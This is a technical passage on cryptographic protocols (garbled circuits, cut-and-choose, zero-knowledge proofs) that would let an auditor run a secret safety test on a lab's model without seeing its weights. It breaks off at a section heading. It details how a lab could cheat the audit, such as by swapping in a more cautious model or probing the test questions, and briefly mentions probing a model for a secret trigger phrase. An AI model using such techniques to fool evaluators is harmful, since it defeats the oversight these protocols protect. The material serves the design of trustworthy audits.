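| 5 | 669 | 664 |
| 3 | about 18,800 | about 18,800 |
| 1 | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |

Keeping 10 circuits instead of 20 halves the traffic but more than doubles the garbling. Below about 5 circuits, each further reduction in traffic requires an enormous amount of computation.

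Zhu and colleagues treat the choice as a game and find that the auditor does slightly better by hiding how many copies it will keep until the lab has committed. If the lab makes b of the n copies bad, it wins only if the auditor keeps exactly those b. The auditor can therefore keep b copies with any probability up to C(n, b) / 2^40 without raising the lab's chance of winning above 2^-40. It saves the most bandwidth by giving the smallest values of b as much probability as this limit allows. If a kept circuit takes 100 times as much bandwidth as a check circuit, the best plan is to garble 180 copies and keep 7 about 96% of the time, 6 about 4% of the time, and fewer very rarely. This uses 57% less bandwidth than tossing a coin for each of 40 copies. With a majority vote and the same bandwidth ratio, the best plan is to garble 514 copies and usually keep 13.

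### Checking 500 questions together

The example audit has 500 questions, so at 40 copies per question it would take 20,000 garbled circuits. Lindell and Riva's *Cut-and-Choose Yao-Based Secure Computation in the Online/Offline and Batch Settings* reduces this number by checking all the copies in one pool. The lab garbles the whole pool, and the auditor opens a random part of it and sorts the rest at random into buckets, one per question. The lab can falsify an answer only if every circuit in some bucket is bad.

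The auditor will almost certainly open a bad copy if the lab has made many of them. A few bad copies may go unopened, but they will probably land in different buckets, where good copies expose them.

For 512 runs, Lindell and Riva need 10 copies per run, of which the auditor opens half and runs 5. The auditor could add 12 dummy questions to its 500 to reach that number, and the lab would then garble 5,120 circuits instead of 20,000. Suppose the lab makes 5 of them bad. The chance that the auditor opens none of the 5 is about 1 in 32. The chance that all 5 then fall into the same bucket is

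(4/2559) × (3/2558) × (2/2557) × (1/2556),

or about 1 in 1.8 trillion. Together these give the lab a chance of about 2^-46. Its best choice is 9 or 10 bad copies, which raises the chance to about 2^-43, still inside the bound.

| Runs in the batch | Copies per run | Kept circuits per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | about 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 11 |
| 32 | 13.3 | 10 |
| 512 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,024 | 7.1 | 6 |
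| 1,048,576 | 4.1 | 4 |

The saving depends on every run using the same circuit, so the lab would have to pad all the questions to the same length.

Lindell's penalty must be changed to work in a batch. Different questions have different answers, so if all the copies shared their output labels, the auditor would soon hold both labels of some output wire and could learn an honest lab's weights. Lindell and Riva instead give each bucket its own secret value, which the auditor can recover only if two circuits in that bucket contradict each other.

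They also show how to do most of the work before the inputs exist. The auditor first gets labels for a string of random bits. After writing its questions, it announces their XOR with that string. This reveals nothing about the questions because the string is random, and a slightly larger circuit undoes the masking. A lab and an auditor could garble and check circuits for weeks while the auditor was still drafting the test, then run only the kept circuits on the day of the test.

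In theory the overhead can fall further. Nielsen and Orlandi's *Cross&Clean* describes a protocol for very large batches that needs, per run, only 2.5 to 2.8 times the computation of a single unchecked garbled circuit. But it assumes at least as many runs as the circuit has gates, and an audit with 500 questions and trillions of gates has far too few runs. Other recent methods, such as authenticated garbling, avoid copying whole circuits.

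### Settling for a good chance of catching the lab

All of these counts assume a malicious lab. Against a covert lab, which cheats only if it is unlikely to be caught, the auditor can use a simpler protocol in which it opens n − 1 of the n copies and runs the last one. A lab that tampers with one copy escapes detection only if the auditor runs that copy, so the auditor catches it with probability 1 − 1/n, which is 90% for ten copies and 99% for 100. If the lab tampers with two or more copies, the auditor is certain to open at least one of them.

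This version has practical advantages for an audit. The lab sends only one circuit in full. There is only one output, so the auditor needs neither a vote nor a penalty that reveals the weights. The lab also has to decide whether to cheat before it learns anything about the questions. But if it cheats and isn't caught, the protocol offers no guarantees, and the lab may both control the answer and learn the test.

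Lindell's protocol has a 99% chance of catching a cheating lab with 8 copies and a 99.9% chance with 11. With n copies the chance is 1 − 2^(1−n), slightly lower than the 1 − 2^-n that applies to the 40 copies used against a malicious lab. The auditor can accuse the lab only over a bad check circuit, because it still cannot reveal contradictions between kept circuits. With 8 copies the lab sends about four in full instead of one, but the two sides garble 12 circuits in total instead of 199. An auditor short of computing power would choose Lindell's version if the lab accepted the penalty.

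The number of copies needed depends on what the lab stands to gain and lose. Suppose a false score is worth G to the lab and exposure costs it F. With n copies, one of them kept, cheating pays on average only if G is more than (n − 1) × F. If F were just the $1 million cap on a first fine under the Illinois act, 100 copies would deter a lab only when the false score was worth less than $99 million. Avoiding a delay to a major release could easily be worth more than that, so the fine or the damage to the lab's reputation would have to be larger to deter the lab.

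### Evidence that a regulator can check

Penalizing the lab also requires proof that it cheated. In the protocol so far, the auditor can say that a check circuit was bad, but the lab can reply that the auditor made up the seed. If the coin toss shows that the auditor is about to open a bad copy, the lab can also refuse to send the seed and blame a network failure.

Publicly verifiable covert protocols deal with both problems. For each copy, the lab signs a statement containing the hash of the garbled circuit and a commitment to its seed. The auditor then collects the seeds of its check circuits by oblivious transfer, so the lab doesn't know which seeds the auditor took. For the copy it means to keep, the auditor takes a random token instead of the seed. The lab sends the labels for its weights only after the auditor shows this token to prove that it doesn't have that seed. By the time the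 lab finds out which copies the auditor opened, it has signed for all of them and the auditor has the seeds.

If a copy is bad, the auditor publishes the signed statement and the opened seed. Anyone can verify the signature, check the seed against the commitment, garble f from the seed and see that the hash doesn't match. The auditor can't frame an honest lab, because that would require forging the lab's signature. In complete protocols the lab also signs its oblivious-transfer messages, so sending a junk seed leaves evidence too.

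This suits a regulator that can impose fines. The evidence is at most a few kilobytes plus a description of f. It contains no weights and no questions, because the lab never puts its weights into a check circuit. The regulator doesn't have to trust the auditor, but it must know the architecture and have enough computing power to garble one full copy.

A bad check circuit proves that the lab garbled the wrong function. Even if all the check circuits are good, the lab can send labels for a different model's weights, or for different weights in each kept circuit.

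## Tying the run to committed weights and test questions

The lab can put its weights into a garbled circuit in two ways. It can hardwire each weight bit as a constant, so that the circuit computes one particular model's answers, or it can supply the weights later as input labels.

If the weights were wired into the circuit as constants, cut-and-choose would be a very strong check. To garble a check circuit again, the auditor would need its full description, including the weights, which it could compare with the published commitment. But opening even one circuit would give the auditor the entire 400-gigabyte model, so no lab would allow it.

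Wiring the weights in would also make the garbled circuit smaller, since every multiplication by a weight could start with half gates, which take 16 bytes each instead of 32. But the ciphertext of such a half gate depends on the weight bit, so an auditor who rebuilds the gate from the seed can read the bit. This reduction therefore can't be used with cut-and-choose either.

If the weights enter as labels, the check circuits contain no weights. That keeps the model secret, but opening the circuits then checks only the function, not the inputs. A lab can garble every copy correctly, pass every check, and then send the labels for a more cautious model. The kept circuits will all output that model's answers.

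The security proofs don't exclude this. In their 2007 paper, Lindell and Pinkas define security by comparison with an ideal world in which both parties give their inputs to a trusted third party. Even there, the lab could submit any weights it liked, and they list input substitution among the things no protocol can prevent.

The auditor therefore also needs guarantees that the lab uses the same weights W in every kept circuit (input consistency) and that W matches the published commitment c (binding).

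### The same weights in every kept circuit

*Fast Two-Party Secure Computation with Minimal Assumptions* (shelat and Shen, 2013) gives an example of what can go wrong if the garbler isn't forced to use the same input in every circuit. The two parties compute a1b1 ⊕ a2b2 ⊕ a3b3, where the garbler holds the a's and the circuit evaluator holds the b's. A cheating garbler sends (1,0,0) to one kept circuit, (0,1,0) to another and (0,0,1) to a third, so the three circuits return b1, b2 and b3. If the circuit evaluator reports the majority value, the garbler learns whether 0 or 1 is more common among b1, b2 and b3, which it could not learn from any honest input.

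In an audit, a lab could use inconsistent inputs to improve its score. Suppose the circuit grades each answer and outputs one bit, refused or not, and the auditor takes the majority of three kept circuits. The lab feeds in three variants of its model, each of which gives a dangerous answer to 10% of the questions. If the variants failed independently, two or more would fail on only 2.8% of questions, so the lab would score better than with any single variant. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the real gain would be smaller. But the lab sends the weight labels after the coin toss, when it knows which copies count, so it could choose variants that fail on different questions.

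Lindell's penalty protocol also needs consistency. Two correct circuits with different weights may give different answers, which would trigger the penalty. But the lab would lose nothing if it had entered junk instead of its weights into the second computation, so it has to prove that the same W went into both computations.

The auditor could cheat in a similar way by putting a different question into each kept circuit. With 20 kept circuits, it would get answers to 20 times as many questions as agreed. This is easily prevented by using a single oblivious transfer for each question bit to deliver the labels for all the copies together, so the auditor chooses each bit only once.

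In 2007, Lindell and Pinkas proposed a second cut-and-choose, on commitments to the lab's input labels. For each weight bit, the lab prepares many pairs of sets. One set in each pair holds commitments to the labels for 0 in all the copies, and the other holds commitments to the labels for 1. The lab shuffles the order of the two sets. The auditor picks a random half of the pairs, and the lab opens the entries in them that belong to check circuits so the auditor can confirm that no set mixes the two kinds of label. In each remaining pair, the lab opens the entries for the kept circuits in only one set. The auditor can't tell whether this is the 0 set or the 1 set, but it can see that all the labels came from the same set.

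With n copies, this takes n × (2n + 2) commitments for each input bit. For 128 copies, that is 33,024 commitments, or about a megabyte, for every bit of the model. The example audit would need 3.4 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). The method suits short inputs, such as a 128-bit encryption key, and even there Lindell and Pinkas later counted 3.3 million commitments in one implementation.

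Their 2011 protocol fixes the labels algebraically instead of with commitments. The lab picks a secret number a for each bit value of each weight wire, and a secret number r for each copy of the circuit. It derives each label from g^(a·r), where g is a public element of a group in which nobody can feasibly recover exponents. The lab fixes all the labels at the start by publishing every g^a and g^r. To open a check circuit, it reveals r, and the auditor computes the labels from the published g^a values. For the kept circuits, the lab sends g^(a·r) for its actual weight bits and proves in zero-knowledge that each wire's values use the same a in every kept circuit.

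They count about 3.5 exponentiations (a slow public-key operation) per bit per copy for the lab's inputs. With 128 copies, the example audit would need 1.4 quadrillion exponentiations. If one processor core managed 50,000 a second, the work would take about 900 core-years, which is expensive, but a company that trains frontier models could afford it.

*Two-output Secure Computation With Malicious Adversaries*, by shelat and Shen, describes a scheme that makes the zero-knowledge proofs unnecessary. The lab derives each label from g^b × h^m, where b is the weight bit, m is a fresh random number for each copy, and g and h are public. If two copies use the same b, dividing one value by the other cancels g^b and leaves a power of h. The lab sends the difference between the two m's, and the auditor checks that h raised to that difference equals the quotient. If the bits differed, the lab would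 have to write g as a power of h to pass the check, which is infeasible. The differences reveal nothing about b, because the m's are random.

All these methods still require the lab to send a label for each weight bit in each kept circuit. At 16 bytes each, the labels for 3.2 trillion weight bits take up 51 terabytes per kept circuit, or about a petabyte for 20 circuits.

*Mosaic* (Khambhati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for Bitcoin, avoids sending a separate set of labels for every copy. It places the labels for one wire and one bit value on a polynomial of degree t, with one point per copy. The circuit evaluator learns t points from the check circuits. One more point determines the whole polynomial, and so the labels in all the remaining copies. This also prevents the garbler from using 0 for a wire in one copy and 1 in another.

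In the example audit, the lab would send one 32-byte point per weight bit, about 100 terabytes, instead of a petabyte of labels. But the auditor also has to verify the points. *Efficient verifiable cut and choose for Glock*, a design note for a related Bitcoin protocol, does this with a commitment to every coefficient of every polynomial. With 20 check circuits, that makes 42 commitments per weight bit, or more than 4 petabytes. This method suits Bitcoin, where only the data posted to the blockchain is expensive, but an audit would have to send more data than if it used the labels.

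### The same weights as in the published commitment

A lab can feed the same wrong model into every copy. The direct way to prevent this is to add the hash function to the circuit. The lab supplies the random strings behind its commitment as extra inputs, each copy recomputes the root of the Merkle tree from the weight wires, and the auditor compares the result with c. Because the commitment is binding, no other weights would pass. This also ensures input consistency, because correct circuits that all output c must have received W.

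*'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits*, a public library of boolean circuits by Archer, Arribas Abril and colleagues, includes a circuit for SHA-256, a standard hash function, that uses 22,573 AND gates per 512-bit block. The weights fill 6.25 billion blocks, so hashing them takes 1.4 × 10^14 AND gates. At 32 bytes per gate, the hashing adds 4.5 petabytes to each kept circuit, nearly 90 times as much data as the labels. The upper levels of the tree add about 0.01% more.

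Switching to SHA3-256, part of the newer SHA-3 standard, would lower the total by 20%. The library lists 38,400 AND gates for its core, Keccak-f, but SHA3-256 takes in 1,088 bits at a time. The lab would have to choose this hash function before publishing its commitment. Hashing only a random sample of the tree's blocks would take far fewer gates, but a lab that changed only a few blocks would probably go undetected.

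In 2013, shelat and Shen considered putting a commitment inside the circuit to enforce consistency, but found none more efficient than the existing methods. They instead used a much simpler hash that is linear in the input bits. The two sides draw a random matrix M of zeros and ones, with one row for each bit of the hash. Each hash bit is the XOR of the weight bits marked by ones in its row. Under free XOR, computing the hash requires no garbled tables.

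For example, suppose the weights are four bits, W = 1101, and a two-bit hash has rows 1011 and 0110. The first row selects the first, third and fourth weight bits, so the first hash bit is 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0. The second row selects the second and third, so the second hash bit is 1 ⊕ 0 = 1. The hash is 01. If the lab switches the weights to 1100, the hash becomes 11, and the auditor notices.

A wrong W would pass one time in four with two hash bits, and with probability 2^-40 with 40, which is the bound in the example audit. The lab also has to append random bits to W so that the auditor can't use the hash to test guesses about the weights. By shelat and Shen's formula, 86 random bits are enough.

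This hash is not binding if the lab knows M in advance. In the example, 0100 also hashes to 01, and anyone with the table can find it by solving two equations. The lab therefore has to fix its inputs before the two sides draw M.

Linearity also lets the auditor compute the hash outside the circuit. Let π be the string made up of the last bits of all the 0 labels on the weight wires. The last bit of the label for a weight bit w is then w XOR the matching bit of π, so an auditor with the labels of a kept circuit can read off W ⊕ π. The check runs like this:

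1. For each copy, the lab commits to both labels on every weight wire and, separately, to the labels it is going to send.
2. The two sides toss coins to draw M.
3. The lab announces the hash of π for each copy.
4. In the check circuits, the auditor works out π from the seed and confirms the announced hash.
5. In the kept circuits, the auditor hashes W ⊕ π and XORs the result with the announced hash of π, which leaves the hash of W.
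6. The auditor compares the hashes of W from all the kept circuits.

In the small example, let π be 0110, whose hash is 10. Then W ⊕ π is 1011, whose hash is 11. XORing the two hashes gives 01, the hash of W.

The announcements take only 40 bits per copy, but the commitments to the label pairs take about 200 terabytes per kept circuit, at 32 bytes per commitment. The labels bring the total to roughly 250 terabytes, compared with 4.5 petabytes for SHA-256.

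However, the linear hash can't replace SHA-256 entirely. It shows that the kept circuits share one W, but the auditor can't compute the linear hash of the weights under c because it can't open c. Somebody must still compute the published hash from the same weights at least once during the run.

### Once per run, per question or per token

The number of SHA-256 checks depends on how the two sides divide the evaluation run. If one enormous garbled circuit covers all 500 questions, the weights enter once and need only one check, because their wires branch to every place that uses them. If each question has its own garbled circuit, the weights need new labels and another check for each one, or 500 times in total. If each token has its own, they need them 500,000 times.

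| Division of the run | Weight labels | SHA-256 check | AND gates in the check per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| One circuit for everything | 51 terabytes | 4.5 petabytes | 0.017 |
| One circuit per question | 26 petabytes | 2.3 exabytes | 8.3 |
| One circuit per token | 26 exabytes | 2,300 exabytes | 8,300 |

These figures are for one kept copy of the whole run. If the run is a single circuit, the check adds little work to the model's own multiplications, but if each token had its own circuit, the check would take far more work than those multiplications.

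The lab can avoid the per-token overhead by carrying labels from one garbled circuit to the next. *RV2GC* (2026) describes a garbled processor that links separate instruction circuits this way. This is safe for weights because a weight never changes and the auditor only holds one of its two labels. But the linked circuits must all be opened or all be kept, since opening one would reveal both labels of every weight wire in the others.

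Linking all 500 questions would therefore give up the batch method of Lindell and Riva, which keeps 5 circuits per question instead of about 20. Even with a SHA-256 check in every circuit, the batch method needs less traffic once a multiplication takes more than about three AND gates. An 8-bit multiplication is well above that threshold, since it starts with 64 AND gates, one for each pair of bits.

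Combining the two hashes takes even less data. The lab could garble 40 copies of a separate circuit that only computes the SHA-256 root, and use the linear hash to show that this circuit and all the question circuits received the same W. The lab would first commit to its labels for every circuit, and the two sides would then draw one M for all of them. The SHA-256 check would take about 90 petabytes for 20 kept copies, and the labels and commitments for 2,560 kept question circuits would add about 0.7 exabytes. Putting SHA-256 into each of those question circuits instead would take 11.6 exabytes.

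A lab that expects many audits might want to do the check only once per model. Brandao (2013) designed a cut-and-choose protocol that leaves both sides with reusable, XOR-compatible commitments to every input and output bit, so that later computations can refer to them. A lab could reuse these commitments from one audit to the next, though it would need one for each of its 3.2 trillion weight bits. Kolesnikov, Kumaresan and Shikfa, in *Efficient Verification of Input Consistency in Server-Assisted Secure Function Evaluation*, address consistency across several runs with the help of a semi-honest server. An audit using their approach would need a third party that both sides trusted to follow the protocol.

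### Holding both sides to the agreed questions

The test is much smaller by comparison, at 9 million bits, and needs 144 megabytes of labels per copy. The auditor chooses these labels itself through oblivious transfer. To add a line telling the model to refuse anything risky, the lab would have to put it into f, where the auditor would find it when garbling the check circuits again.

The lab could still try to swap the two labels for a question bit, so that an auditor who asks for 1 gets the label for 0. To prevent this, the lab must commit to the labels for question bits in a known order, 0 first, and the auditor confirms the order in the check circuits. The lab shuffles the order for weight bits, because a label's position would otherwise reveal the bit.

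The lab needs protection too, since an auditor could replace the agreed test with a harder one, or with questions designed to extract information about the weights. The auditor can publish a hash commitment to the questions before the run, and the circuit can recompute the hash to check that the questions match. Hashing 9 million bits with SHA-256 takes about 17,600 blocks and 400 million AND gates, which come to 13 gigabytes when garbled. With one circuit per question, the auditor would commit to each question separately, and each garbled hash computation would take 26 megabytes.

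The result of this check would normally go to the auditor, which doesn't help the lab. The circuit should therefore output an answer if the hash matches and zeros otherwise, which requires one more AND gate per output bit. The lab garbles the circuit itself, so it knows the condition is there, but it still can't tell whether the questions are fair. An auditor accused of asking the wrong questions could open the commitment to a regulator without showing the lab anything.

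### Selective failure

Cryptographers call the junk-label attack on oblivious transfer "selective failure". The lab learns a question bit by seeing whether the auditor has to stop. Opening circuits doesn't expose the attack. In the version shelat and Shen describe, the garbler builds the circuit with the correct labels and puts the junk only into the transfer.

The lab can learn more than one of the 9 million bits by using many junk labels at once to test a guess. Suppose it suspects that the test contains a certain question from a public benchmark. It takes the 180 bits that encode the question's first ten tokens and, for each bit, replaces the label for the opposite value with junk. The auditor can finish only if all 180 bits match the guess. If the auditor has to stop, the lab can blame a network fault, offer to start again, and try another guess.

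One defence is input encoding, which splits each question bit into random shares that XOR to it. With three shares, a 1 becomes 100, 010, 001 or 111, each equally likely, and a 0 becomes 000, 011, 101 or 110. Suppose the lab spoils the label for 0 on the first two shares. The auditor can then continue only with 111 if the bit is 1, or only with 110 if it is 0, so the chance of continuing is one in four either way. The lab learns something only if it spoils a label on all three shares. With 40 shares, the auditor's chance of finishing differs between a 0 and a 1 by at most 2^-39.

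The auditor can use fewer than forty transfers per question bit by letting the question bits share their random bits. Lindell and Pinkas got down to four transfers per bit this way, or 72,000 for a question of 18,000 bits. In 2013, shelat and Shen built a better encoding from Reed-Solomon codes, a type of error-correcting code. By their formula, a question of that length needs about 18,700 transfers. The circuit recovers the real bits using only XOR gates, which add no ciphertexts to the garbled circuit.

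Cut-and-choose oblivious transfer, which Lindell and Pinkas introduced in 2011, stops the attack without any encoding. Before the transfer, the auditor secretly decides which half of the copies it will open. It then enters its question bit and this choice together, and receives one label for each copy it will run and both labels for each copy it will open. The lab can no longer use good labels for the opened copies and junk in the transfer, because the labels for opened and run copies come from the same transfer.

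The construction resembles the simple oblivious transfer with two public keys, one working and one useless. The auditor sends two working keys for each copy it will open, and one working key and one useless key for each copy it will run. The lab can't tell the two kinds of pair apart, so the auditor adds a zero-knowledge proof that half of the copies have a useless key. A second proof shows that the auditor asked for the same bit in every copy. Once the lab has sent all the garbled circuits, the auditor announces which ones it is opening, and proves that it originally chose them by showing both labels for the first question bit in each.

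The transfers take about 11.5 exponentiations per question bit per copy. With 128 copies, the example audit needs 13 billion exponentiations, or about three days on the same processor core. Input encoding would take less computation because it works with the fast batch transfers, which need only about a hundred public-key operations in total. Either method takes little computation compared with checking the weights.

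If the lab puts junk into only a few copies, the auditor may keep one that it can't run. It ignores that copy without telling the lab and relies on the others. If the lab puts junk into many copies, the auditor will almost certainly find some in the check circuits. It can then stop and accuse the lab openly, because it sees both labels in the check circuits and would have found the junk whatever its questions were.

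## Which audits need many copies and which need one

When the lab garbles the circuits, cut-and-choose needs many copies because opening a circuit that the auditor also runs would reveal the weights. If the auditor garbles, opening the circuit reveals the test questions instead, which the auditor may be willing to disclose after the run. The number of copies therefore depends on how long the questions must stay secret from the lab.

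| Questions stay secret from the lab | What the audit needs | Garbled circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | A proof by the lab | None, or one |
| Until the run is over | A circuit that the auditor garbles and then opens | One |
| Permanently, so that the auditor can reuse them | Security for both sides' secrets | 40 copies with cut-and-choose (10 per question in a large batch), or one authenticated circuit |

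### Public questions

If the test is a published benchmark, the auditor has nothing to hide. The lab can run the model on its own machines, announce the answers y, and attach a zero-knowledge proof that it computed them correctly. In the setting that *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes, the architecture is public and the lab has published a binding commitment to its weights. The auditor accepts exactly when some set of weights matches the commitment and produces y from the questions x, which covers claims 1 to 3 together. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents such a system for a DeepSeek model, using a zkSNARK that anyone can check against the public commitment.

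An auditor can keep the questions secret until the lab has published its commitment c, then hand them over and ask for a proof. Training on the questions then wouldn't help the lab, because the new weights wouldn't match c. But the lab could still run the model on them privately, see a bad score and pull out of the audit with some excuse. An auditor who wants the answers fixed before the lab sees either the questions or the score needs a different protocol.

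### One circuit, garbled by the auditor

Jawurek, Kerschbaum and Orlandi (2013), in *Zero-Knowledge Using Garbled Circuits*, turned Yao's protocol into a way of proving statements such as "I know a string whose SHA-256 hash is y". The party that wants to be convinced garbles the circuit, and the party with the secret runs it. In their setting the garbler has no secret at all. An audit stretches this slightly, because the auditor has one until the lab has committed to its answers:

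1. The auditor garbles f, with the SHA-256 check of the weights included. It sends the garbled circuit and the labels for its question bits, but no decoding table for the outputs.
2. The lab gets the labels for its weight bits by oblivious transfer, so the auditor doesn't learn which ones it took.
3. The lab runs the circuit and ends up with one label for each output bit. It can't tell which bits they stand for.
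4. The lab sends a commitment to those output labels.
5. The auditor opens the entire circuit. It reveals the seed, the questions and the random numbers it used in the oblivious transfers.
6. The lab garbles f again from the seed and compares the result with the circuit it ran. If anything differs, it stops.
7. If everything matches, the lab opens its commitment, and the auditor translates the labels into answers.

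The order of the last four steps protects both sides. The lab has to commit before the auditor opens the circuit, because opening it reveals both labels of every output wire, and the lab could then claim any answers it liked. Before then, the lab can produce only the output labels that follow from the inputs it holds, a property cryptographers call authenticity. To claim a different answer, it would have to guess a 128-bit label.

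The lab withholds its output labels until it has checked the circuit. Orlandi (2016), in *Faster Zero-Knowledge and Applications*, explains why this makes cut-and-choose unnecessary. The garbler has no secrets to protect, so it can reveal all its randomness, and the other side can redo the garbler's whole computation. The lab checks the same circuit it ran, so it is certain to find a wrong gate. The auditor doesn't need to check anything, because it garbled f itself. The auditor garbles and sends one circuit, which the lab runs once and then garbles again. With cut-and-choose, the two sides would garble 40 copies and send about 20 of them in full.

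Holding the auditor to the agreed questions also becomes easier. The auditor publishes a commitment to them before the run and opens it in step 5, when the lab can read the questions and see whether they were fair. But the lab then knows all 500 questions and can train its next model on them, so the auditor has to write a new test every time.

The lab can still refuse to open its commitment at step 6. By then it can decode its own answers, so a lab with a bad score might refuse and claim that the circuit was faulty. The auditor can guard against this by signing a hash of the garbled circuit at the start and signing the seed when revealing it. If the circuit was faulty, the lab can show a regulator the signed hash and seed, neither of which contains any weights. If the lab can't produce this evidence, the regulator can count its refusal as a failed audit.

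### If the lab skips its check

Garbling the whole computation again takes a lot of compute, so a lab that trusts its auditor might skip it. A malicious auditor could then garble a different function g, such as one that ignores the questions and returns weights, and the lab would hand over g(W) without noticing.

The answers in the example audit hold at most 9 million bits, so one such run would leak up to 1.1 megabytes of the 400-gigabyte model. Copying the whole model this way would take about 356,000 runs. An auditor could do more damage by having g compute something short and valuable, such as whether the model responds to a suspected secret trigger phrase.

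The lab also has to check the oblivious transfers, so the auditor reveals the random numbers used in them. Otherwise the auditor could mount a selective-failure attack on the weights by putting junk labels in the transfers, even if the circuit itself is correct.

### One ciphertext per AND gate

Half gates take two ciphertexts per AND gate because the circuit evaluator must not learn the bits on the wires. When the questions are public, the lab knows both the questions and the weights, so it already knows every bit in the computation. Frederiksen, Nielsen and Orlandi pointed out in *Privacy-Free Garbled Circuits* that the garbling then has to provide only authenticity, which takes less data.

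The AND gate from the three-digit example can show how. On wire a, 417 stands for 0 and 862 for 1. On wire b, 238 stands for 0 and 593 for 1. As a toy hash of a single label, square it and keep the last three digits, so that 417 gives 889 and 238 gives 644. The auditor makes 889 the output label for 0. For 1 it uses 166, the last three digits of 862 × 593. It then sends a single number, 889 − 644 = 245. The lab gets its output label as follows:

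- If a is 0, it squares 417 and gets 889.
- If a is 1 and b is 0, it squares 238 to get 644 and adds 245, which also gives 889.
- If both are 1, it multiplies 862 by 593 and gets 166.

The lab has to know a and b to choose the right calculation, so this method doesn't work when the bits are secret from it. But knowing the bits doesn't let the lab pass off a 0 as a 1, because it can't compute 166 without having both 862 and 593.

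In this version XOR gates need a ciphertext too. Zahur and colleagues removed the XOR ciphertext by using only one of their two half gates, the one in which the circuit evaluator knows an input. Each AND gate then takes 16 bytes instead of 32.

If the questions stay secret until the end of the run, the lab knows only the weights while it runs the circuit. It can still use the smaller gate wherever one input is a weight bit, because that half gate requires it to know only one input. This covers the 64 AND gates at the start of every 8-bit multiplication. It also covers the entire SHA-256 check, because the lab knows every value in a hash of its own weights. This shrinks the check from 4.5 petabytes to about 2.3. The gates that add up the products still need 32 bytes each.

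### 3.2 trillion oblivious transfers

With the auditor as garbler, the lab needs an oblivious transfer for each of its 3.2 trillion weight bits.

In Orlandi's timed example, one party proves that it knows the secret key behind an AES encryption. The proof takes about 31 milliseconds, including 29 for oblivious transfers for the 128 key bits. At that speed, the transfers for the model's weights would take 23 years on one machine. The batch technique from 2003 would be much faster, taking about four days if it let a server handle 10 million transfers a second. The auditor would send two encrypted labels per bit, or about 100 terabytes in total, compared with a petabyte of weight labels for 20 kept circuits.

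Oblivious transfers dominate the AES proof because it has only about 55 AND gates per secret bit. In the example audit, the multiplications alone have at least 170,000 AND gates per weight bit, so the transfers would be a small part of the work.

The lab would need 500 times as many transfers if every question had its own set of weight labels. Linking the circuits avoids this. Linking causes difficulty in cut-and-choose but not here, because the auditor opens all the circuits together at the end.

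### Vector-based proofs

In 2020, Heath and Kolesnikov, in *Stacked Garbling for Disjunctive Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, still described garbled circuits as the fastest way to prove statements about large boolean circuits. A year later there was a much more efficient method that needs no garbled circuit. The lab commits to the value on every wire with a tag. For each value w, the lab holds w and a tag m. The auditor holds a key k and a secret number Δ, which is the same for all wires, and k = m + w × Δ. To change w afterwards, the lab would need a new tag, which it could not compute without knowing Δ. The two sides can generate long vectors of these tagged values with little communication.

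Additions need no messages, because both sides can add their tags and keys. For a multiplication c = a × b, the auditor computes k_a × k_b − k_c × Δ. If the product is right, the result equals one number the lab knows plus Δ times another. If the product is wrong, the result also contains a Δ² term, and at most two values of Δ would let the lab pass. The auditor checks all the multiplications at once by combining them with random coefficients.

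*QuickSilver*, by Yang, Sarkar and colleagues, reduced communication to one bit per AND gate, compared with at least 128 bits for a garbled gate. In 2021 a single processor thread could prove 7.7 million AND gates a second. The method also works directly on whole numbers, for about $2.50 in cloud computing per trillion multiplications. At that price, the 8.5 quadrillion multiplications in the example audit would cost about $21,000, not counting the model's other operations. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, needs even less communication. Yang and colleagues proved the product of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, about a billion multiplications, in 10 seconds with 25 megabytes of traffic.

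Neural networks also contain steps that are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. *Mystique*, by Weng, Yang and colleagues, addressed this in the same year with a protocol that lets QuickSilver handle boolean and arithmetic circuits in a single proof. Weng (2024) presents this as a step towards zero-knowledge machine learning. *JesseQ* (2025) improved on QuickSilver's performance by 40% to 200% on tasks that include matrix multiplication.

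For public questions, these proofs are a better choice than a garbled circuit. But they convince only the auditor who holds Δ, so a regulator who wanted to check the result would need its own proof. The lab must also know the questions before it starts, so the proofs can't commit the lab to its answers while the test is still secret.

### Questions that the auditor wants to reuse

Good test questions are expensive to write, and an auditor who wants to compare this year's model with last year's needs to ask both the same ones. Some questions are classified and can never be shown to the lab. In these audits, neither side can open the garbled circuit used for the test. Cut-and-choose gets around this by making many copies of the circuit, opening some to check them and running the test on the rest. Another solution, available since 2017, needs only one garbled circuit.

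Wang, Ranellucci and Katz (2017), in *Authenticated Garbling and Efficient Maliciously Secure Two-Party Computation*, have the two parties build the garbled circuit together. The lab is still the garbler and the auditor still runs the circuit, but the lab no longer knows everything about the tables it sends. Each wire has a random mask bit, which is the XOR of one bit held by the lab and one held by the auditor, so neither side knows the mask. The auditor sees only masked values as it runs the circuit. For an AND gate with masked inputs a' and b', and masks p, q and r on the wires a, b and c, the masked output is

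(a' ⊕ p)(b' ⊕ q) ⊕ r = a'b' ⊕ a'q ⊕ b'p ⊕ pq ⊕ r.

Before the run, the two sides carry out a preparation phase that gives each a share of every mask and of every product pq. Each side can then compute its own share of the masked output for all four rows of the table, because the remaining steps use only XOR.

The lab encrypts its shares and sends them. The auditor decrypts one row, as in an ordinary garbled circuit, and XORs the lab's share with its own. Suppose a and b are both 1, and the masks on a, b and the output c are 1, 0 and 1. The auditor sees masked inputs 0 and 1. The correct output is 1, so its masked value is 0, and the lab and the auditor might each hold a share of 1. If the lab changed its share to 0, the auditor would get a masked output of 1 and continue as if a AND b were 0.

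Authentication tags prevent this. The auditor holds a secret string Δ for the whole circuit and a random key for each of the lab's shares. The tag for a share of 0 is the key, and the tag for a share of 1 is the key XOR Δ. With Δ = 1011 and a key of 0110, the lab's share of 1 has the tag 1101. To claim that its share is 0, the lab would need to send 0110, which it can't work out without knowing Δ. With a 40-bit Δ, the lab's chance of guessing the tag is 2^-40, the bound in the example audit.

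The lab can still corrupt a row so that the auditor has to stop if it decrypts that row. But which row the auditor decrypts depends on masks that the lab doesn't know, so the lab learns nothing about the questions from a stop.

With only one circuit, the lab can't feed different weights into different copies, but it can still feed in the wrong weights, so the SHA-256 check is still necessary.

### What cut-and-choose still offers

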